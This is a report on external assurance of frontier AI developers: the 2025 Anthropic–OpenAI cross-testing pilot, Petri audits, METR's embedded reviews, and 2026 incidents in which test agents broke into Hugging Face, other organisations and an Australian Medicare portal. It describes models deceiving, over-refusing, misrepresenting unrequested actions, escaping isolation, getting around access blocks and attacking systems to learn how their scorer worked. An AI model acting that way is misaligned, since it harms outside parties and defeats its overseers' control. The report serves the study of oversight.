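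Tests like these tend to favor the other developer's model. A prompt that someone has refined until it makes GPT-4o fail may not work on Claude, even if a slightly different prompt would. Claude's lead on instruction conflicts is therefore weak evidence that it was better at handling them, and OpenAI cautions that this was not a like-for-like comparison. The tie on scheming is also less reassuring for Anthropic, because Claude might have done worse on scenarios built to expose its own weaknesses.

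Other choices put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. Anthropic tested them with software that it had optimised for Claude. In most of the tests that involved tools, the models had to write their commands as ordinary text instead of using OpenAI's built-in method. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6% of all transcripts, and Bowman and colleagues attribute these errors almost entirely to their own setup. The software also discarded the models' private reasoning between turns, which could have worsened the performance of o3 and o4-mini in long tasks.

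OpenAI's attempt to treat the models equally made the comparison fairer in one sense, but it also gave a worse estimate of how OpenAI's models would perform when customers used them as intended. OpenAI's API lets a customer give instructions in a separate developer message, a feature that Claude lacked, so OpenAI left this message out of the comparison. With the message, o3 scored above 0.98 on the tutor test, where 1 is perfect.

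The same model name could refer to different settings in the two reports. OpenAI mostly tested Claude with reasoning on, while Anthropic's main auditing tests had it off. OpenAI found that this setting affected results, though not always as expected, since Claude Opus 4 schemed more with reasoning than without.

Anthropic could not use tests that depend on a model's private reasoning text, while OpenAI quoted Claude's reasoning at length. OpenAI found that o3 usually wrote openly that it intended to lie, whereas Claude Opus 4 tended to avoid such language while still acting deceptively. A tester who searched only for explicit plans to deceive would have caught o3 more often than Claude Opus 4. In some runs, models from both companies wrote that they might be in a test.

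Claude, as a judge, might favour Claude models. Hiding a model's name helps, but a judge may still prefer answers that resemble its own. Anthropic later tested for this bias in *Petri* (2025), a public version of its auditing tool, by having five models from three developers score the same transcripts. GPT-5 gave several OpenAI models better scores than the other judges did, but agreed more closely with them about other companies' models. The two Claude judges agreed with each other more than any other pair did. Anthropic calls the evidence that judges favour their own model family slight, and none of it shows how far the pilot's judge favoured Claude.

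Each company published findings favorable to the other. Anthropic found o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned overall as its own models. OpenAI reported that Claude followed instructions better than OpenAI's models did, and pointed out grading errors that had hurt Claude's results. Companies trying to embarrass each other would probably have left these findings out. It is harder to rule out that each company was lenient because the other would be reporting on its models too.

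Neither company presents its results as exact comparisons. Bowman and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, say that absolute scores are not meaningful because they depend on a "fairly arbitrary" choice of seed prompts, though clear differences between scores usually reflect real differences in behaviour. This caution matters for the refusal results, because each company found the other's models too ready to refuse, but on different tasks. Anthropic found o3 overcautious about routine work in areas such as cybersecurity, while OpenAI found Claude overcautious about obscure factual questions. An average of the two refusal rates would hide this difference.

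### What the companies learned

OpenAI says that Anthropic's findings mostly matched its own research priorities, and that it had already seen similar strengths in its reasoning models. It found Anthropic's tests of whistleblowing and of strange spiritual conversations more novel. Bowman and colleagues say they learned about limitations in Claude and found ways to improve their tests. The main benefit may thus have been independent confirmation of known problems. This is useful to outsiders, who otherwise have only each company's description of its own products.

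The two companies differed over how much effort the tests took. OpenAI called them straightforward to run, but suggested that shared software and standards would make them easier. Anthropic complained of substantial logistical work and expected such exercises to remain a small part of its safety testing. Bowman and colleagues saw more promise in publishing test materials, so that other developers and outside evaluators could use them without close coordination.

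### Behaviour without compliance

The pilot did not test whether either company followed its safety framework, including whether it had run its required tests before release, protected its model weights, obtained the right approvals or reported incidents. For example, OpenAI could have run all its tests on Claude Opus 4 without learning that Anthropic had relaxed a security standard a week before releasing the model.

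The tests also had little to do with the capability thresholds in the frameworks. Anthropic measured whether models would help a simulated user with a weapon, but not how much that help would add to what the user could already do, which is what most framework rules about weapons depend on.

The pilot provided evidence mainly about the effectiveness of safeguards trained into the models. The companies had relaxed some external filters, and Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that untested safeguards might have blocked many of the misuses they found. The pilot also could not have stopped a dangerous release, because all six models were already on sale.

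### The dispute over access

Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude after the tests had ended, about four weeks before the reports were published. Wired, as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*, reported that this happened on a Tuesday. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) dates the announcement to Friday 1 August, so the cut-off was most likely on 29 July.

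Anthropic said it blocked OpenAI's access to its Claude models because OpenAI's technical staff had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in the run-up to GPT-5. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to use the service to build a competing product. They also forbid reverse engineering, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*.

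OpenAI called its use of Claude "industry standard" and said it was disappointed. The American Bazaar reports that OpenAI had connected Claude to internal tools to compare it with OpenAI's own models on coding, writing and safety. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. The published statements don't settle whether OpenAI broke the terms, because that depends on what its staff did with the results.

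Both companies said that the dispute had nothing to do with the pilot, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. The timing fits this, since Anthropic didn't interrupt any tests and both reports came out. But the episode exposed a problem for any reviewer who is also a competitor, because comparing two models' safety can use the same access, and some of the same staff, as comparing their coding skills. Anthropic, the company under review, could also withdraw the access that OpenAI needed to test its models.

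### Testing rivals without a joint exercise

Anthropic followed its own advice about publishing test materials and released Petri in October 2025. It comes with 111 seed prompts, which Anthropic says can approximately reproduce the pilot's results. Anthropic used it to test 14 models from several developers through public APIs. Five models took turns as auditor and as judge, producing 2,775 scores for each model tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 scored as the safest and were roughly tied. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok-4 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 deceived users at rates that Anthropic found concerning.

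Some of the pilot's technical problems returned. Kimi K2 and an open-weight OpenAI model often failed to use the test's tools correctly, which made their results harder to interpret. The simulated users also didn't sound human. They used the word "curious" 233 times as often as people did in a large collection of real chats, and such habits could help a model recognise that it was being tested.

Anthropic released *Petri 2.0* in January 2026, partly to fix this. It rewrote unrealistic seed prompts and added a filter that made the auditor revise implausible messages. Together, these changes cut Claude models' remarks about being in a test by a median of 47%. They also made some temptations too inconspicuous for a few models to notice, so a lower rate of misconduct in the new version may partly reflect missed opportunities.

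The new version had 181 seed prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 acted as auditors, and three models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as judges. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had the best results overall. Grok 4 stood out for taking actions nobody had requested and then misrepresenting them when asked.

Anthropic began including such comparisons in its pre-release documents in 2026. *Petri*, a set of published notes on the tool, describes its use in testing Claude Mythos Preview. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 conducted the conversations, and models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored them. Judges from three developers are a clear improvement on the pilot's single Claude judge, although models from different companies still share many blind spots.

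Anthropic publishes the ranking, competes in it, and wrote most of the questions. It has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds tools for testing AI, so that others will regard the results as neutral. This removes one conflict of interest, but reducing the influence of Anthropic's original choices will require new seed prompts from outside the company.

Anthropic and OpenAI also discussed a second round of mutual tests in 2026. According to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*, they came close to an agreement. The proposed contract would have been legally binding, given each company API access to the other's commercial models, and forbidden both to keep the other's data, according to *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试* from the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻.

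Reports conflict on what happened next. On 22 September, *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) described the negotiations as continuing. Two days later, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) said the deal had collapsed after reaching the contract stage. Ehsan's version seems more likely, since The Information placed the talks earlier in the year and wrote that the companies had "neared" a deal. No signed agreement had come to light by 4 December 2026. The draft excluded unreleased models, so even if signed, it would not have let either company check the other's next model before launch.

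## Reviews with inside access and evaluators on site

Some outside assessors have seen far more of an AI developer than Anthropic and OpenAI showed each other in 2025. The nonprofit evaluator METR has read Anthropic's confidential reports, interviewed its staff and studied results from models the company had not released. Since October 2026, six METR employees have also worked inside Anthropic with roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. This kind of access lets an assessor answer questions about compliance that public documents and model tests leave open. But the company still decides who gets access and can keep some evidence out of the published reports.

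### One claim at four levels of access

Suppose a developer announces that before releasing a model, it ran 1,000 tests to check whether the model would help with biological weapons, that the model failed none of them, and that an employee with no stake in sales approved the release. The table shows how each further kind of access could reveal a problem with this claim.

| Access | What the assessor finds | What is wrong with the claim |
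|---|---|---|
| Confidential documents | The full test report names an earlier version of the model than the one on sale | Nobody tested the product that customers use |
| Staff interviews | The approver got the results an hour before launch and believed the date was fixed | The approval was a formality |
| Logs and test records | Testers ran the 1,000 tests three times, and the report gives only the run without failures | The model did fail some tests |
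| Lasting presence | A month after release, engineers loosen a filter because customers complain, and nobody repeats the tests | The claim no longer describes the product |

Reviewers who see only documents can easily miss these problems, even if nobody has forged anything. An approval email looks the same whether or not the approver had time to read the results. Assessors on a short visit could discover the rushed approval and the missing test runs if they asked the right questions, but they would miss a change that engineers make after the visit.

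### Choices in a compliance review

A company that wants outsiders to check its compliance has to decide how much to show them and what will happen afterwards. Homewood and colleagues divide this into six choices and suggest three levels of ambition for each. By the time they wrote in 2025, Anthropic and G42 had committed to commissioning such reviews.

| Choice | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
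|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A large accounting firm | An accounting firm and a specialist evaluator | An accounting firm and subject experts |
| Evidence | Documents on how the company intends to govern itself | These, plus internal reports and staff interviews | All of this, plus technical evidence such as monitoring systems and code |
| Method | Grade the framework as written | Check a short list of controls | Check a full list of controls |
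| Disclosure | Only that a review took place | The overall result in public, and a summary privately to key parties | A summary in public, and detailed results privately to key parties |
| Response to broken rules | No delay to any action | Delay certain actions until the company complies in a few key areas | Delay certain actions until it complies in key areas |
| Timing | No fixed schedule | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

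The standard in the minimalist column is very low. A company could meet it by hiring an accounting firm to read its organisation charts, ignoring the findings and announcing that a review had taken place. This could be worse than no review if customers took the announcement as a sign of safety.

Homewood and colleagues also discuss stricter options that are in none of their three columns. A company could publish a detailed report with follow-up actions, or delay certain actions until it complied in every area. It could also tie reviews to events such as model releases, which would suit AI because developers often replace their leading models.

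Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine slow-moving matters such as governance periodically, carry out extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and use automated monitoring for things that can change overnight. Auditors would state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse when any of those assumptions stopped being true. In the invented example, the clean test result would lapse when the engineers loosened the filter.

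More access also creates security risks. A reviewer who learns how a company protects its model weights could misuse that information or store it carelessly. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They suggest recording which files a reviewer opens, limiting each reviewer's access to what the task requires, and keeping the most sensitive documents in a reading room.

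METR takes similar precautions. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public information to material that only a small internal group may see. But in March 2026 someone stole a key that METR used to run public models, and in May attackers tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either case. Developers therefore have a legitimate reason to limit what evaluators see, and outsiders will find it hard to tell when they are using security as an excuse.

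### How much the auditor takes on trust

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), with auditors relying less on the company's word at each higher level. At AAL-1, auditors can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. AAL-2 requires more inside information and covers the whole company. At AAL-3, auditors would take still less on trust, and AAL-4 would rule out serious deception.

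Auditors need more evidence at higher levels. This can include the internal workings of models, training processes, records of computing use, governance records and interviews. If a company can't safely hand something over, Brundage and colleagues suggest showing it to a few members of the audit team on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarise it.

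METR's evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 before its release seems close to AAL-1. METR could send requests to the model for ten business days and used five tasks to test its abilities in AI research. Anthropic could then edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. METR did not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies (METR, 2026).

An evaluator with an employee's access has much of what AAL-2 requires. Such access falls well short of AAL-4, because a company that wanted to deceive an auditor could also hide the relevant facts from most of its employees.

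### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports on how dangerous it thinks its models are and why. METR has reviewed several of these reports since October 2025. For its first review, METR used internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Anthropic's February 2026 report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work contained redactions, but METR (2026) read the full version and found that it generally presented its evidence clearly.

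METR was much more critical of another report from the same month. In that report, Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Part of its evidence was a survey of employees who used Opus 4.6. METR (2026) objected that the survey had too few respondents, answer options that were too coarse and poorly framed questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely.

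The miscount probably mattered less than the small sample. Suppose a company asks ten randomly chosen employees whether a model could replace a researcher, and all ten say no. At 95% confidence, up to 26% of the whole staff could still believe the model could do so. If one of the ten had left the question blank, the figure would rise only to 28%. The miscount still illustrates what a reviewer with inside access can catch, because someone with only a summary of the survey can't recount the answers.

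METR said it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the report. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had emerged since Opus 4.6's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field. Anthropic therefore seems to have been right about the risk, but its published argument didn't establish this. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report along the lines they had discussed, but the review came too late to affect the release.

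Besides the survey, the February report relied on internal research tests and internal monitoring for signs that research was speeding up. METR had seen some of this material through other projects, but it says in the updated version of its review that it did not examine whether Anthropic was justified in leaving the material out of the public report.

The most important disagreement so far concerns a threshold in Anthropic's own rules, which is meant to give early warning that AI is dramatically speeding up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and said that the threshold appeared to have been crossed, according to thezvi's *AI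 R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). Testing a model could not resolve this dispute about compliance, because the threshold depends on how fast a company's research is moving.

METR had unusually good evidence on that question. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR studied about 11 weeks of internal data, from mid-August to late October, and interviewed employees. It estimated that scores on Anthropic's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports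 that employees who used the most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. That figure comes from informal polls and interviews, so METR's warning in May about such surveys also applies to it.

Readers can check very little of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR says that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

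Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks. This is a serious argument, because some of the evidence of danger is itself dangerous to publish. For the same reason, the public has to trust METR most where the stakes are highest. According to thezvi, for example, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers can't judge whether anything is likely to slow the acceleration.

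### Six evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work with "employee-like access". The company said it wanted evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. The six evaluators have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools roughly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with the evaluators as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks.

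METR's team is on the highest of three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which carries a Reuters report, describes the tiers. Evaluators on the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those on the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators may challenge in public. Those on the highest tier also get employee-like access and have similar publishing rights.

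METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and safety practices even if Anthropic dislikes them. Anthropic may require redactions only in narrow categories, including customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture, whereas it could remove anything non-public from METR's November report. METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

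News reports differ on the limits that apply to customer data, privileged information and model architecture. NDTV says that METR cannot see them at all, while CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* and UA.News describe them as grounds for redaction. The difference matters because evaluators can take information into account even if it is redacted from what they publish, but they have to rely on the company's description of anything they cannot see.

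SecureBio, the biology nonprofit, has a much narrower role on the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, after publishing a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights afterwards. For now, if no review appears, readers won't know whether SecureBio is still working or Anthropic has refused permission to publish. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

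As of 4 December 2026, there was no public record of what the embedded team had found or what Anthropic had asked it to remove. McCandlish said that METR's November report came from a separate project that began well before the team moved in.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September 2026 that his company would also give outside evaluators employee-like access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with four organisations.

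| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Six people for four months; OpenAI approves in advance which employees they may speak to |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards success | Only this run; a second project, on monitoring, still needs an agreed scope |
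| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Depending on the project, the assessors can get access to unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines. Apollo plans two reports, and OpenAI cannot demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

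The rules on talking to staff are stricter. Under the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo cannot publish information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it by other means. In the invented example, Apollo could not report that the approver had only an hour to read the results unless OpenAI confirmed it or a log showed it. Apollo may say that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how the refusal limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from false rumours, but it also makes interviews less useful for discovering problems that nobody wrote down.

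Critics say these terms fall well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that the scopes were very narrow, that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)).

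OpenAI's point about standards is fair, but Altman had specifically promised employee-like access. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, said he had watched outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access. He said he had asked colleagues why these talks were necessary after Altman's promise, and nobody had a good answer.

None of the four projects in OpenAI's programme examines whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, as thezvi notes. Most concern effectiveness, such as whether monitoring would catch a model that hid its intentions. A second project with Transluce, planned for early 2027, comes closest to a compliance check because it would cover how test results affect decisions to release models.

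Google and Meta have also let METR examine risks inside their companies. In February and March 2026, they joined Anthropic and OpenAI in a pilot study of whether AI agents that developers use internally could escape human control. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report discloses. Google and Meta have since signed the White House Accord, but its promise of an outside auditor or evaluator is looser than letting evaluators work inside the company for months.

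### Small teams chosen by their hosts

A team of six can read only a small part of what a large AI developer produces. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says that employee-level access also means receiving as many documents as an employee does, and he expects the team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with them. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks, but Krell points out that those examiners work in bigger teams, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure.

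How much this matters depends on what the evaluators are looking for. Suppose a company makes 200 safety decisions a month and the team checks 20 of them at random. If staff broke the rules in 20 of the 200, the team would have an 89% chance of finding at least one breach. If they broke the rules only once, the chance would be 10%. A small team can therefore detect frequent violations but will usually miss an isolated one, even though it could lead to a disaster.

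Evaluators are more likely to find a breach if they stay longer. If staff broke the rules once a month and the team checked 20 decisions each month, it would have a 72% chance of finding at least one breach within a year. These figures assume that the evaluators know about all 200 decisions made each month and choose the sample themselves. If the company chose the 20, finding no breaches would be little evidence of compliance.

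Evaluators can also use AI to read more, but after investigating the Hugging Face incident, METR warned that the AI agents it relied on had much worse judgement than human researchers, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Hiring more staff would be a better remedy, and METR had the money to do it. It says it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

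The host's control over access is harder to overcome. Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own evaluators, and both had earlier sought considerable control over what outsiders could publish, according to the Reuters report that NDTV carried. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons. These can be good reasons, but Apollo can't verify them without seeing the withheld information.

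The evaluators' main defence is to be open about the limits. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that evaluators disclose any redactions and limits on their access. Disclosure would at least let readers discount conclusions based on partial access. It works better if readers treat a claim as unproven when the company withholds the evidence for it, as FATF's assessors do when a country fails to produce evidence.

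Evaluators who share an office with the people they assess may also come to like and trust them. They may soften criticism to protect a working relationship or to get their access renewed. Rotating evaluators would reduce this risk, though new ones would need time to learn how the company works. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and OpenAI's protocols also cover these.

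METR's record offers some reassurance. After a year of reviewing Anthropic's reports, it still said that the company might have crossed one of its own thresholds. But METR's staff did most of that work before they had spent months in Anthropic's offices, so the record is weak evidence of how they will behave after a year there.

Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that if evaluators have to explain publicly what they saw and how they analysed it, other scientists can tell which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to their hosts. But this safeguard is weakest when a company redacts the most informative evidence, as Anthropic did in November.

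### Beyond documents and model tests

Inside access has so far helped most clearly by providing evidence about unreleased models. According to thezvi, someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had not sped up, apart from one jump with Mythos. The scores of unreleased models make that argument untenable. Adding the latest of these models raised the estimated growth rate of capabilities from about 1.7 to 1.9 times the earlier rate. An auditor limited to published documents and released models would have had an out-of-date picture of the company.

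Inside access also lets assessors test safeguards that customers never encounter. METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents within the company, and reports finding weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. Outside testers could not have found them by sending requests to Claude. Evaluators with access to records of real use could also repeat OpenAI's check on how a model's awareness of being tested distorts test results.

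Cotra thinks that evaluators should spend less effort verifying companies' claims, because most claims about loss of control are too vague to confirm or refute. She would rather have them investigate open questions and produce new evidence, as scientists do. This approach suits long stays on site, where an evaluator can follow up an unexpected result instead of working through a list the company agreed to in advance. But the public won't learn from it whether a company followed its rules. Someone still has to check each rule in the framework against the approvals, logs and test records. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has yet published an outside review that does this for its whole framework.

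## What the incidents of 2026 say about earlier assurances

When an AI agent breaks into a real computer system, the break-in is evidence of how well a safeguard works, even though nobody designed it as a test of that safeguard. Developers have described three such cases from 2026 in some detail. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three other organisations, also during hacking tests. In June, an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the public learned of this only in September.

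| | Hugging Face | Anthropic's three cases | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the event | 11–13 July | The earliest in April | 19 June, Australian time |
| When the developer knew | 20 July | 23–24 July | By 12 August |
| Who found it | Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents | Anthropic, which searched its records after OpenAI's disclosure | OpenAI, in a review it began after the Hugging Face breach |
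| When the developer told those affected | 20 July | 27 July, with one organisation still unreached on 30 July | 10 September |
| Safeguard, as described afterwards | Isolation from the internet and from other agents | No internet access | None described |
| Earlier system card or framework text on it | None cited | None cited | None cited |

The dates come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and government emails that Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out in order.

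The gap in the last row matters. Each company could have promised in advance, in a system card (also called a model card) or a safety framework, how it would contain models under test, but neither company's account cites such a promise. Both accounts describe the safeguards in hindsight, when it is easy to remember an intention as firmer than it was. A reviewer should therefore ask for the dated text that was in force on the day of the incident. California's fines depend on showing that a company broke its own framework, and nobody can show that without the text.

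### Detection and notification

OpenAI gave its warning nine days after the first break-in at Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

Nine days is also the count most favorable to OpenAI. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent reach the internet without permission and use an improvised message board where agents left notes for one another. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the hacking test, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after a second alert, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service that supplied them with software. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day. Counting from the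 alert of 27 June, OpenAI took 23 days to stop the tests for good.

Anthropic took at least 12 weeks to discover its earliest case, but then told the organisations within three days of identifying all three. OpenAI took about 54 days to find the Medicare breach and another 29 to report it. (TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives a total of 84 days, one too many, because it counts from the American date to the Australian one.) OpenAI attributed the reporting delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was reasonable because the review covered billions of agent runs, but OpenAI had warned Hugging Face on the day it found the connection.

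A reviewer should record when someone able to act acknowledged a developer's warning as well as when the developer sent it, because the date of notification alone can be misleading. OpenAI sent its warning of a breach to an email address that the agency in charge of Medicare keeps for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the message almost 36 hours later, and it took nine days for the prime minister's office to hear of the breach. The government was responsible for part of that delay.

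### Broken, missing or inadequate rules

OpenAI had the technical rule, but it failed. The company had cut the test machines off from the internet, but agents got out through previously unknown flaws in the software service. Many tests shared one login to that service, which weakened the isolation and also let supposedly separate agents find each other.

OpenAI is now writing rules on which kinds of model behaviour staff must escalate and who may stop a test. This suggests that the staff on call on 27 June broke no rule in their response to the alerts, because no such rule existed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. Both can be true, and if there was no rule to break, an assessor who checked only compliance would have had nothing to report.

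Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access, but the test machines were online. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm whose test environment it was using. A source told Axios that the environment had internet access on purpose, to make the tests realistic, and that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures (Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026)). On either account, nobody checked the connection before the tests began. Anthropic lists such a check among the measures that could have prevented the breaches.

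Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. That view is fair for a model that had received false information about its surroundings, but less convincing for Claude Opus 4.7, which recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company's systems and carried on. A newer research model stopped when it realised its target was real, but Anthropic rightly warns against reading a trend into three uncontrolled cases.

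In the Medicare case, the agent was supposed to use the internet. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending, and when the portal blocked its access to some information, it found a way around the block. It ran without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. No public account describes a control that would have kept such an agent from attacking a site it was allowed to visit, so there probably wasn't one. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had opened patient records, and the Australian government called the impact relatively minor.

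### The investigation by METR and Redwood

The Hugging Face breach is the only one of the three with a published outside investigation. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They studied about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged, and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They found that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

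METR's investigators disagreed with OpenAI about the agents' motive. OpenAI's report describes agents looking online for solutions to their tasks. METR found that the agents had worked out how to produce the required answers within hours, but wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. If METR is right, hiding the answers better would not have removed the motive.

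OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. After METR pointed out the limits of this selection, OpenAI invited the team back and provided a much fuller set. METR says it significantly revised its report as a result. But the team had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. The team noticed no lies in the model's analysis but wasn't confident that it would have caught them.

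The investigation provides much less evidence on whether OpenAI's assurances were sound. The parties agreed to investigate seven questions, nearly all about the agents' behaviour. The effectiveness of safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes were out of scope. Nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later, so the report cannot settle whether staff should have stopped the test on 27 June. The team also did not check OpenAI's claim that its present monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should trace misbehaviour back to training and ask whether the developer's fixes would address the cause, which could take months.

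### Whether a review could have helped

The next table is inference, and hindsight makes it generous, because a reviewer in spring 2026 would not have known where to look.

| | Desk review | Cross-lab test | On-site review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Only with confidential incident records | Probably not | Probably, from late May |
| Anthropic's cases | Possibly, if the test agreement left internet access unclear | Not the open connection, but perhaps Opus 4.7's persistence | Yes, by checking the connection |
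| Medicare | The lack of a notification deadline, but not the breach | Possibly, with a simulated website that refuses access | Only with a targeted search of records |

A cross-lab test like the 2025 pilot would have missed the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face incident, an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. It would also have made GPT-5.6 Sol look safer than it was inside OpenAI. After the incident, OpenAI found that models could become over 100 times less likely to attack outside their task when they ran with the instructions and software of its products. If a model did this in 5% of research runs and 0.05% of product runs, a rival running 1,000 independent tests on the product would have only a 39% chance of seeing it at least once.

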